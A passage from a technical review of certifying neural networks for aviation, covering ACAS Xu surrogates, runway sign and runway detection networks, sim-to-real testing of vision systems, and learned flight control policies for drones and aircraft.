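The study covered 304,000 boxes, for aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, which the researchers considered usually the worst case. Including all speeds would raise the number to about 36.8 billion boxes. At the same rate, the slower tools would need between 660 and 870 years on the same equipment. Many computers could share the work, but checking grid points takes far less computation.

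Christensen and colleagues compared networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and networks whose layers shrink towards the output. They reported that the two best versions agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. These averages include many easy cases. When the aircraft are more than 10,000 feet apart, 95 per cent of the table's answers are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that answer would be right 95 per cent of the time. When they are less than 5,000 feet apart, only 15 per cent of the table's answers are "clear of conflict". The networks' accuracy fell as the aircraft came closer.

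The memory figures for this study are puzzling. Christensen and colleagues quote 122 megabytes for the networks with 50 neurons per layer and 162 kilobytes for the store. But one network of that shape needs only about 53 kilobytes, and Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 study, gives 3 megabytes for the original set of 45 networks.

Neither study ran its system on an avionics computer. Damour and colleagues left that for later work. Christensen and colleagues compared their system's size with avionics memory but measured its speed on a desktop workstation with an Intel Core i9 processor. HCAS took 20 microseconds per input on average and VCAS took 46. ACAS X updates its advice once a second, so an avionics processor could be a thousand times slower and still keep up on average. These averages don't establish the worst-case time, because the store is a search tree and the number of steps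 in a search depends on the input.

### Why agreement with the table is not yet safety

Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, extended the certification argument for the hybrid system. They treat the table as the specification, so exact agreement with it shows that the system meets its requirements. The evidence for the table, such as simulated encounters and a 2014 flight test of ACAS Xu on NASA's Ikhana drone, then also applies to the network, as long as the hybrid and table-based systems handle inputs between grid points in the same way.

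The network also copies the table's errors. In the earlier example, the table's advice was to fly on because the chance of collision in the model was 0.05 per cent. Suppose real intruders turn towards the aircraft more often than they do in the model, and the true chance is 0.5 per cent. Flying on then loses 50 points on average and turning still loses 10, so the aircraft should turn. But the table's advice is still to fly on, and the network's output is the same. The safety net stores nothing for this state because the network and the table agree.

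If the table rests on a wrong assumption about how intruders fly, simulated encounters based on the same assumption will not reveal the error. The designers need evidence from real encounters, or at least from a model that someone else built from different data. A network that copies the table perfectly therefore meets the requirement set by the table, but the evidence that its performance in simulation will carry over to real flight is the same as it was for the table.

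Agreement in single situations is also weak evidence about a whole encounter, because each piece of advice changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters with the 45 original networks. They worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. For each group of these states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the positions from which the networks would have given the command needed to reach that group. They repeated this step until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, they had found a full encounter in which the aircraft obeys every instruction and still nearly collides.

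To make the analysis manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the states to a grid before running the networks. When the rounded system failed, they refined the grid until they found encounters in which the original networks failed too. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They could prove the rounded system safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

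Such a collision can happen because the network copied the table badly or because the table's own advice leads to it. A safety net would prevent collisions of the first kind but reproduce those of the second. Ruling out both requires a proof that covers the network and the aircraft's motion together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, proposes a general method for such proofs, which reuses results from control theory and can cover unlimited time.

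### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace's first attempt at certification was for a function much less critical than collision avoidance, where wrong advice could be catastrophic. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs too much computation. An unsuitable suggestion might waste fuel, but the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function is at design assurance Level D, which corresponds to minor failure conditions.

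According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results showing that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed how such evidence could demonstrate compliance with the airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement under project number SP06883WI-Q in an issue paper, the document it usually uses for novel cases. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which set minimum performance standards for aircraft equipment.

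The FAA required the network to meet Level D in full, even though it was only one part of a larger software product. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that existing processes can accommodate a neural network, but they do not publish the network's size or error rate. The agreement sets a precedent for the kinds of evidence the FAA will consider at Level D. Other developers cannot learn from it how closely a network must match the algorithm it replaces, and a Level A function would need far stronger evidence.

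## Vision networks trained on rendered images

Engineers can compare a surrogate network with its table at every grid point. No table gives the correct answer for every image a camera might record, so developers have to test a vision network on labelled samples. Rendering makes these samples easy to produce, but the argument for transfer to real images then depends on how well a score on rendered images predicts the score on real ones.

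### What a renderer leaves out

Labelled images take much less time to produce in a simulator than from real flights. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a program that places a virtual camera near airport signs in the flight simulator FlightGear, captures the view and calculates a box around each sign. It produced about 30 labelled images a minute on a PC without a graphics processor. A trained person needs about 20 seconds to label one photograph of a runway, according to Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. At that rate, their 200,000 photographs would take about 1,100 hours to label, in addition to the time spent on the flights.

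A basic renderer draws what an ideal camera would record in an instant, but a real camera needs time to collect light. The camera that Balduzzi and colleagues flew had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images at dusk were darker than the scene looked to the people on board. A longer exposure would have brightened the images but added blur. If the aircraft rotates at 10 degrees per second, the view turns by 0.05 degrees in 5 milliseconds and by 0.2 degrees in 20 milliseconds. At the focal length of the LARD 2.0 images, 887 pixels, these rotations smear the runway over 0.8 and 3 pixels, and 3 pixels could be most of a distant runway's width.

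Dirt and raindrops on the lens distort patches of the image, which stay in place while the scenery moves. A simulator with a rain setting may draw a grey sky and falling rain but no drops on the lens. Satellite imagery shows the runway's paint as it was on the day of the photograph, and a simulator that draws standard markings may leave out faded paint and tyre rubber. Image compression can add blocky patterns with false edges.

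Developers can imitate many of these effects. The Swiss company Daedalean, which built the system that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, can add colour fringes, dark corners and sensor noise to its rendered images. It can also apply style transfer, which gives one set of images the look of another.

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) at Xwing, a developer of autonomous aircraft, compare cameras with radar. They argue that engineers can model each step of radar detection from physics, but that lighting and weather affect a camera image in too many ways to model in practice. They conclude that engineers have to judge a vision network statistically, by its performance on data that represent real conditions.

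### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev and colleagues used FlightGear to build a system that finds airport signs while an aircraft taxis. It classifies them as mandatory instruction signs (red background) or information signs (yellow background). The first version used 500 rendered images from four US airports, split into 55 per cent for training, 15 for validation and 30 for testing. The network was YOLOv2, a compact object detector, with an input of 128 × 128 pixels. It had to find more than 95 per cent of the signs.

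This version only informs the pilot, so the researchers assigned it to design assurance Level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, had already worked out how a network could meet that level. They treat the trained network as the software's low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write the code. DO-178C does not require Level D developers to trace or verify low-level requirements, so the network can meet this level even though nobody can trace its weights. The evidence that the network works then comes almost entirely from tests.

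The network at first did worse on the rendered test images than on the validation images. The researchers examined the failures, corrected the causes and retested the network until it passed. One common cause was too few training images for a particular condition. Another was a mistake in the simulator set-up that made the labelled boxes inaccurate. Rendered labels are exact only if the program that computes them is correct. The repeated testing makes the final score less convincing, because the test images had influenced the training.

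Dmitriev and colleagues took about 50 real images from YouTube videos filmed in cockpits during taxiing and labelled them by hand. The network found more than 99 per cent of the signs in the rendered and real test images combined, but the researchers give no separate score for the real images. If the combined set had 150 rendered and 50 real images with one sign each, the network missed at most one sign, so it found at least 49 of the 50 signs in the real images.

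Even so, 50 images are a weak test of the 95 per cent requirement. A network that finds exactly 95 per cent of real signs would miss at most one in 50 with a probability of

0.95⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 0.28

The frames also came from other people's cameras, through a video service that compresses its images. The researchers later used them for further training, so the frames could no longer serve as an independent test.

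In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe a more critical version that alerts the crew or brakes automatically, for example if the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without clearance. They assigned it to Level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements do apply and the tracing problem arises again. To solve it, they run two different networks and compare their answers.

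| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, 19-layer core | Faster R-CNN, 50-layer core |
| Training images | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks. A conventional program passes on the first network's answer if both report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures the overlap as the area that the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and requires at least 0.32. For two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a distance *d*, the overlap is

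(*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

where *w* is the width of a box. A shift of half the width gives 0.33 and still passes.

The researchers chose this threshold to keep the output available more than 95 per cent of the time, based on FlightGear images with an average overlap of 0.66. They report a standard deviation of 0.54, which must be a mistake, since a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The curve they fitted has a standard deviation of about 0.15.

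The argument for Level C is that a wrong answer goes undetected only if both networks make the same mistake, so each network needs only Level D. Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds. They met 14 directly and used the two-network design to justify five. The remaining four concern tests of the executable program, but they tested the trained models instead.

This argument depends on the networks failing independently. Suppose each network misreads a sign in one image in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in one image in a million. But if a tenth of the errors have a common cause, such as faded paint that neither simulator draws, both are wrong in about one image in 10,000, and they may well give the same wrong answer. Using two simulators makes common errors less likely, but only tests on real images could show how many remain, and the 2023 study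 reports none.

It reports none on an avionics computer either, because the researchers regard the move to target hardware as ordinary software work. That seems optimistic, given how much conversion can change a network's output. MathWorks' *Incorporating Machine Learning Models into Safety-Critical Systems*, a training announcement, presents a runway sign case study that extends to hardware implementation.

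### Daedalean's runway guidance

Daedalean tested its landing system in real flights. Cima and colleagues describe a project with EASA, from July 2019 to March 2020, that used landing guidance to develop the W-shaped process. In this process, engineers verify the trained model, convert it into an inference model, and then verify the inference model. Balduzzi and colleagues report on the FAA project that followed, from September 2020 to September 2021. The system gives guidance in daylight and good visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway.

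Its camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runway, and a second receives a crop of 128 × 128 pixels around it and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position and smooths the result over time. It also needs the runway's true width *W* from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look the same as a wide one far away. If the runway appears *w* pixels wide and *f* is the focal length in pixels, its distance is

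*Z* = *f* · *W*/*w*

The developers used over 200,000 photographs and over 30,000 rendered images, so only about 13 per cent of the data were simulated. The photographs came from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. The developers kept several sets of about 2,000 images out of training to measure the network's errors.

The table shows errors in one of the six numbers, the distance in the image between the near end of the runway and the point where its edges would meet if extended. The last column gives the share of errors smaller than the standard deviation the network predicted. This share should be about 68 per cent if the predicted standard deviations are right and the errors are normally distributed.

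| Images | Median error (pixels) | 95% of errors below (pixels) | Within predicted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Real, random frames | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches left out, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches left out, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches left out, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways left out entirely | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

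The network's median error was twice as large on random real frames as on rendered images. On runways that were new to the network, the median error was eleven times as large as on random real frames. Unfamiliar runways therefore increased the error much more than the change from rendered to real images did. The network was also overconfident on new runways, where nearly three-quarters of its errors exceeded the predicted deviation. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that it had memorised some features of the runways in its training data.

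The results on random real frames overstate the network's performance, because some of those frames were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. The table also shows results from partway through training, and the project never collected a separate test set. The table doesn't measure the full sim-to-real gap either, because the network had trained on both rendered and real images. A network trained only on rendered images will probably do worse on real ones, as in the runway-detection experiment described earlier, where adding some real training images raised the score.

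Altering real photographs can also make training images differ from those taken in flight. In one case, the training software rotated the images at random to add variety, although pilots usually approach with the wings level. The network's estimates then showed a slight vertical bias on wings-level approaches.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carrying the system made two flights in Florida, with FAA staff taking part. The system displayed its guidance while a pilot flew the aircraft.

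| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with brief losses on two during deliberate sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Guidance on all, despite severe glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |

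On the two failed approaches, the parallel runway came into view first and the system could not identify the right one. It detected that its estimate was very uncertain and gave no guidance, which is safer than giving a wrong position. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. The system also failed to engage for the final landing, which was after sunset and therefore outside its operating conditions. FAA pilots remarked that they could see the runway in the evening when the system did not detect it.

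At Vero Beach 12R the system slightly underestimated both distance and altitude because the runway width in the database, *W*, was slightly wrong. Both estimates scale with *W*, so the approach angle was still correct. A test on images rendered from the same database would have missed this error, because the drawn runway would have had the same width that the software used.

The flights could not show how precise the system was, because the only reference was GPS with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. On the first approach, the system stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the time. The vertical angle is measured from a point 1,000 metres beyond the start of the runway. At the closest distance, 0.3 nautical miles or 556 metres, an altitude error of 10 metres therefore changes the angle by

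arctan(10 / 1,556) ≈ 0.37 degrees

which is more than the deviation in question. The researchers reduced the problem by correcting the GPS altitude to match the height at touchdown.

### From missed images to failed landings

Safety targets apply to flights or flight hours, so the developer has to work out how often errors in single images lead to a failed approach. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives a notional target that a runway finder should fail to detect the runway on at most one approach in 10,000.

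An approach in the Daedalean project lasted about 90 seconds, or 540 images. Suppose a network misses the runway in 1 per cent of images, and an approach fails if the network misses it in 30 consecutive images (five seconds). If the misses were independent, the probability of failure would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁸ per approach.

Now suppose that misses cluster because glare or an odd background persists. After each miss, the next image is also a miss with probability 29/30, so a run of misses lasts 30 images on average. To keep the overall miss rate at 1 per cent, there must be about

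540 × 0.01 / 30 = 0.18

runs per approach. The probability that a run reaches 30 images is (29/30)²⁹ ≈ 0.37. This gives 0.18 × 0.37 ≈ 0.067 long runs per approach, so about one approach in 15 fails. The score per image is 99 per cent in both cases.

The worst case is easy to calculate. With *N* images per approach, a miss rate *p* and failure after *k* misses in a row, every failed approach uses up at least *k* misses. The average approach contains only *Np* misses, so

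P(failed approach) ≤ *Np*/*k* = 540 × 0.01 / 30 = 18%

The score per image alone guarantees Durand and colleagues' target only if *p* is at most 10⁻⁴ × 30 / 540 ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, or one miss in 180,000 images. Developers can justify a higher *p* if they measure how the misses cluster.

One measure of clustering, which Balduzzi and colleagues calculate for their system's errors, is the integrated autocorrelation time

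*τ* = 1 + 2(*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + *ρ*₃ + …)

where *ρₖ* is the correlation between errors *k* images apart. For estimating an average, *n* correlated images are worth about *n*/*τ* independent ones. In the clustered example, *ρₖ* ≈ 0.966ᵏ and *τ* ≈ 58. Forty approaches with 21,600 images are then worth only about 370 independent images.

Even 370 may be too high, because some errors persist through every approach to the same runway. If a network confuses one airport's taxiway with its runway, another thousand images from that airport will mostly repeat the error, and images from other airports won't reveal it. Gariel and colleagues therefore want the final test data to be collected by an independent party, or at least to come from separate flights. They also want maximum error rates for specific situations, such as a certain kind of weather, instead of a single average score.

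When a network steers, its errors affect what the camera sees next. For example, if an aircraft drifts left while taxiing, its camera gets an unusual view of the centreline, which can make the next position estimate worse. Scoring the network on separate images therefore can't show where the aircraft would end up. TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, uses a network to estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) ran the complete system in the flight simulator X-Plane and searched automatically for conditions in which it failed. In some of these conditions, the simulated aircraft left the runway. They then retrained the network using these results, which eliminated several kinds of failure.

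### Image distances and artificial damage

Real test images are expensive, so developers would like to use a calculation to show that rendered images are close enough. One common measure describes each image by a list of features and compares the averages *μ* and covariances *Σ* of the two sets:

*D*² = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

It is quick to calculate and needs no labels. A developer can use it to rank simulators or to check whether adding sensor noise brings the rendered images closer to real ones.

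However, a small distance does not guarantee a small difference in errors. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the rendered images. In one real set, every image is slightly brighter, which shifts the mean to 0.5 without affecting the network, so *D*² = 0.25. In another real set, 99 per cent of images match the rendered ones, but 1 per cent contain glare that shifts the feature by 5 and makes the network fail. The mean is now 0.05 and the standard deviation 1.117, so *D*² = 0.05² + 0.117² ≈ 0.016. *D*² is therefore about 15 times smaller for the dangerous glare than for the harmless change in brightness.

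Durand and colleagues also recommend using a distribution discriminator to check whether a test set covers the operating conditions. Developers could train another to tell rendered images from real ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible discriminator is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance defined earlier. If a discriminator's true accuracy is 75 per cent, the distance is therefore at least 0.5. An accuracy of 50 per cent does not establish that the distance is small, because a better discriminator might tell the images apart.

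A small total variation distance between rendered and real images would guarantee that a network has similar error rates on both. But harmless differences, such as in the texture of the grass, probably put the distance close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless for the same reason as the worst-case bound on simulated flights.

Perturbation tests directly measure how much a network's output changes when the developer adds a known amount of blur, rain or darkness to an image with a known label. These tests can isolate a single cause and cover conditions worse than any the developer has flown in. They can also reveal what a network relies on. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of runway images to see which parts influenced the output. If blurring the trees beside a runway changes the estimate, the network may have learned to recognise the airport.

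The case against relying on perturbations is that they cover only effects someone has thought of, and each one is itself a small simulation. Artificial drops may not bend light as real water does, and real rain also dims the light and makes the runway shiny. Durand and colleagues note that most formal methods for checking networks consider noise in individual pixels, which can represent sensor errors but not changes in brightness, saturation or scale. Under its own rules, Daedalean treats altered photographs as synthesised data and excludes them from the validation and test sets.

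A bad result from either method is therefore more informative than a good one. If modest blur makes a network stop detecting the runway, the developer has found a fault without flying, but a network that withstands every artificial effect may still fail in real glare. Durand and colleagues want developers to validate any simulator through flight tests. A developer could render the views from a recorded approach and compare the network's errors on each rendered image with its errors on the matching real one. Close agreement on several runways in clear weather would be a good reason to trust rendered clear-weather views of other runways, but validating rendered fog would still require recordings of approaches in fog.

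## Control policies trained in simulation and flown on aircraft

A policy's commands affect the measurements it receives next, so recorded data can't show how well it would fly. Evidence that it transfers from simulation has to come from real flights. Several research groups have published detailed measurements for small drones, but the public evidence for fighter aircraft consists mostly of statements by developers and air forces.

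### A fixed-wing drone in Norway

In September 2021, Bøhn and colleagues flew their attitude policy on a Skywalker X8, a flying wing that weighed 3.8 kilograms with its equipment. The policy ran 50 times a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer, alongside a flight controller running the open-source autopilot ArduPlane. A pilot on the ground handled take-off and landing without the policy, and could switch back to ArduPlane or manual control at any time.

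In the first flights, the drone oscillated so much, especially in pitch, that the researchers had to halve the policy's commands to keep it in the air. The simulator had shown no such oscillations. The researchers suspected that it overestimated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting the simulated pitch damping to a tenth of its value helped only a little. They then took a policy trained with a delay of 10 milliseconds between command and response, their estimate for the real system, and ran it in simulations with longer delays, where similar oscillations appeared. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds almost eliminated the oscillations in flight, although the researchers believe that the real delay is much shorter.

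A simple formula helps to explain this. A delay of *τ* seconds shifts an oscillation of *f* cycles per second by

360 · *f* · *τ* degrees

of its cycle. At two cycles per second, 10 milliseconds amount to 7 degrees and 100 milliseconds to 72. If the lags in the control loop add up to 180 degrees, each correction arrives when the aircraft is already swinging back, and makes the swing larger. A policy that remains stable with the longer delay has a margin left for anything else that slows the real aircraft's response. The 100 milliseconds may therefore have compensated for several simulator errors at once, and the flights don't reveal which.

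Two smaller differences remained. The drone settled slightly off the commanded angles, which it had not done consistently in simulation. Several changes to the training reduced this offset but did not remove it, so the researchers measured it and adjusted the commanded angles to compensate. The drone also rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. The simulator had overestimated the propeller's torque, so the policy had learned to counteract a force that was largely absent in flight. A new policy, trained without propeller torque, rolled more evenly in a brief test.

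As a baseline, the researchers ran ArduPlane's attitude controller on the same hardware, so that both controllers had the same delay. Apart from the offset, the two controllers responded similarly to sudden changes in the commanded angle. By one measure, the policy's control signals were 2 per cent rougher than ArduPlane's in roll and 44 per cent rougher in pitch. These runs took place in gusty wind averaging 12.5 metres per second, about 70 per cent of the drone's cruising speed.

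The two controllers flew slightly different aircraft. After the ArduPlane runs, the drone suffered structural damage that the policy did not cause, and the researchers repaired it with a new wing and duct tape. The policy coped well with the altered drone, but the repairs make the comparison with ArduPlane less exact. The study also describes two days of flying without giving the number of flights or pilot interventions, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

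Bøhn and colleagues also varied the policy's inputs one at a time, near level flight, to see how it responded. Compared with ArduPlane, it reacted about three times as strongly to an error in pitch and seven times as strongly to the rate of pitching, but about a fifth less strongly to an error in roll. Control engineers can compare such figures with those of conventional autopilots, which makes the policy easier to interpret. But the figures apply to only one flight condition and don't show how the policy's output depends on its last ten sets of measurements.

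### Racing drones

Racing pushes policies much closer to the limits of the aircraft, and a drone that misjudges a gate usually crashes. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to win races against human champions. Swift does all its computation on board. One network finds the corners of the gates in the camera images. Conventional software combines these with other measurements to estimate the drone's position and motion, and a small policy turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.

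A policy trained only in the original simulator performed poorly on the real drone. The researchers therefore flew the drone around the track while a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with external cameras, measured its true position. They used these recordings to correct the simulator in two ways:

*x̂* = *x* + *e*,  *a* = *a*₀ + *d*

Here *x* is the drone's true state and *x̂* is the state that the policy receives, so *e* is the error in the drone's estimate. Since this error looked random, the researchers drew it from a fitted random process. The second equation adds a correction *d* to the predicted motion *a*₀. This correction was mostly repeatable, so they calculated it from similar moments in the recordings. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

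The corrections depend on the track, the drone and its sensors, so the races are limited evidence of how Swift would perform elsewhere. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if its surroundings look different from how they did in training, for example because the lighting has changed.

Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time. The ten losses are more informative about its reliability. Swift lost four races after colliding with its opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower, so collisions decided at least eight of the 25 races. This was partly because Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of crashing.

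In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi that prohibited external positioning systems, even during preparation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. The team's drone weighed 966 grams and had one camera. An NVIDIA Orin NX computer ran the network that finds the gates. The policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, ran 500 times a second on the flight controller's 480-megahertz processor and set the motor commands without a conventional controller in between.

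The team trained several policies in a simplified simulation, varying most physical properties by 40 to 50 per cent. It named each policy after its best two-lap time in seconds. The most reliable, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of its failures to development problems or hardware. The fastest, M16, took 16.56 seconds. The team won the knockout tournament against human pilots, using M17 in the quarter-final and M16 in the semi-final and final. The official results, however, list no finishing time for either drone in the final.

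The researchers compared these results with 100 simulated flights for each policy. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate. Every policy succeeded in about 90 per cent of its simulated flights. The simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates, and some of these errors caused real crashes. In applications other than racing, too, a developer who sees simulated and real flight times agree might reasonably trust the simulator's failure rate, which could still be wrong.

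M17, the policy that won the main time trial, crashed in two of its first four flights. Hard turns combined with vibration exceeded the 16 g limit of the drone's accelerometer, and the false readings quickly corrupted the position estimate. The team then changed the software to use accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the readings were too far from the prediction. The next three flights succeeded. M17's success rate was therefore 50 per cent before the change, 100 per cent after it and 71 per cent over all seven flights. Only the 100 per cent figure describes the final software, and it is based on three flights.

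The camera cable also bent under load and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the track with half its images damaged, but two flights ended in crashes. In one the camera failed completely, and in the other the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. The flexible camera mount shifted after impacts and repairs, so the team flew a lap with a cautious policy and then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the predicted outlines of the gates matched the images.

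The crashes came from sensors and cables, and none of these faults was aerodynamic. On M16's fastest run, the policy kept control even though the measured forces and motor speeds at times differed from the basic model by more than 30 per cent. Domain randomisation seems to have worked well for the properties that the team varied.

Results can also be weaker in an unfamiliar hall than in a laboratory. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that its drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in an arena without it. The opponents also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equipment.

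### One policy for ten quadrotors

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a single policy to fly many different quadrotors without retraining. They generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, motors and dimensions, trained a separate policy for each, and then trained one small network to imitate all 1,000 policies. The network has 2,084 parameters and runs directly on the quadrotors' flight controllers.

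The network adapts through a memory of 16 numbers, *h*, which it updates at every step:

*hₜ* = *F*(*hₜ*₋₁, *oₜ*),  command = *G*(*hₜ*)

where *oₜ* is the latest set of observations. The weights in *F* and *G* stay fixed in flight, but *h* changes with the aircraft's responses. The researchers found that a simple linear formula could predict a simulated quadrotor's ratio of thrust to weight from *h*, accounting for 95 per cent of the variation. The policy had never received this ratio as an input.

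A single control policy trained in simulation flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, the Crazyflie, it followed a fast figure of eight with a typical error of 19 centimetres, compared with 17 centimetres for an earlier policy trained specifically for that drone. The shared policy also kept control with a mixture of two- and three-blade propellers, and outdoors in wind gusting to 10 metres per second.

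Some of the quadrotors bobbed up and down. Their velocity measurements came straight from an external motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the measurements arrived late. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds. This explanation is plausible because the policy seems to estimate the motors' power from changes in velocity. The policy also did worse outside the range of its training. When they tested it in another simulator on a quadrotor with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, it stayed in control but made large errors in height. The maximum ratio in training was 5, and limiting the ratio to 5 solved the problem.

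Eschmann and colleagues conclude that errors in the simulated physics matter less for transfer than delays and other details of the flight software, but Kaufmann and colleagues name physics as one of the two main causes of the gap between simulation and reality. Speed may explain the difference. The indoor flights in *RAPTOR* reached 3 to 4 metres per second, while Swift raced at up to about 22, where aerodynamic forces are larger and harder to model. Timing caused problems in both *RAPTOR* and the Norwegian flights, so developers have good reason to measure the full delay from sensor to actuator before refining anything else.

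A policy with memory is also harder to test, because the same observation can lead to different commands depending on the preceding seconds, so each test case has to be a sequence. The training sequences lasted five seconds, but the researchers noticed no deterioration in real flights that continued for several minutes, until the battery was empty.

### Full-size aircraft with networks that learn in flight

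NASA and Boeing went further in their F-15 programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009, by letting networks change their weights during flight. Emami and colleagues divide the programme into two phases. In the first, networks estimated how the aircraft responds to its controls, and from 2003 the system updated these estimates in flight. The flight controls never made full use of the updated estimates, so this phase tested the networks' ability to describe the aircraft much more than their ability to help fly it.

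In the second phase, with flights from 2006 to 2008, a network corrected the commands of a conventional controller. Suppose the pilot asks for a pitch acceleration *a*, and a model predicts that an elevator deflection *u* will produce *f* + *gu*. In its standard form, such a controller commands

*u* = (*a* − *f* − *n*) / *g*

where *n* is the network's estimate of the model's error. To take an invented example, let *f* be zero, *g* be 2 and *a* be 10. Without a correction, the controller deflects the elevator by 5 degrees. If damage halves the elevator's effect, those 5 degrees produce an acceleration of only 5. Once the network has learned that *n* is −10, the deflection rises to 10 degrees and the aircraft responds normally again.

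This is roughly the benefit NASA saw in pitch after simulated structural damage. After control-surface faults, the results were mixed, and the pilot's corrections sometimes set off roll oscillations. Emami and colleagues explain that fast learning can act like an oversensitive controller and drive the control surfaces to their limits. A pilot who feels a weak response will also pull harder, and the combined correction can be too large.

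The engineers changed the network's inputs, made its weights shrink gradually and stopped it from learning while errors were small. Results had improved considerably by 2009, when the F-15B retired. In its next programme, NASA looked for adaptive controllers that engineers could understand more easily and verify thoroughly.

Learning in flight has since reached a business jet. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, tested such a controller on a Cessna Citation II, which belongs to the class of aircraft covered by CS-25, Europe's certification rules for large aeroplanes. They call it the world's first flight demonstration of its kind in this category. As *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* explains, the controller repeatedly estimates a simple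 local model of the aircraft from its measurements, which in its usual form is

Δ*xₜ*₊₁ ≈ *F* Δ*xₜ* + *G* Δ*uₜ*

where Δ*x* and Δ*u* are small changes in the aircraft's state and the controls. It then chooses commands that keep a long-term cost low. Because *F* and *G* come from the aircraft itself, the controller depends less on an accurate simulator. But its behaviour can change between take-off and landing, so ground tests of one fixed version can't describe it fully.

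*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) describes a neural policy trained in a Citation aircraft simulator built from flight data. The paper assumes perfect sensors and reports only simulation results, with a flight test expected later.

### The X-62A's air-combat agents

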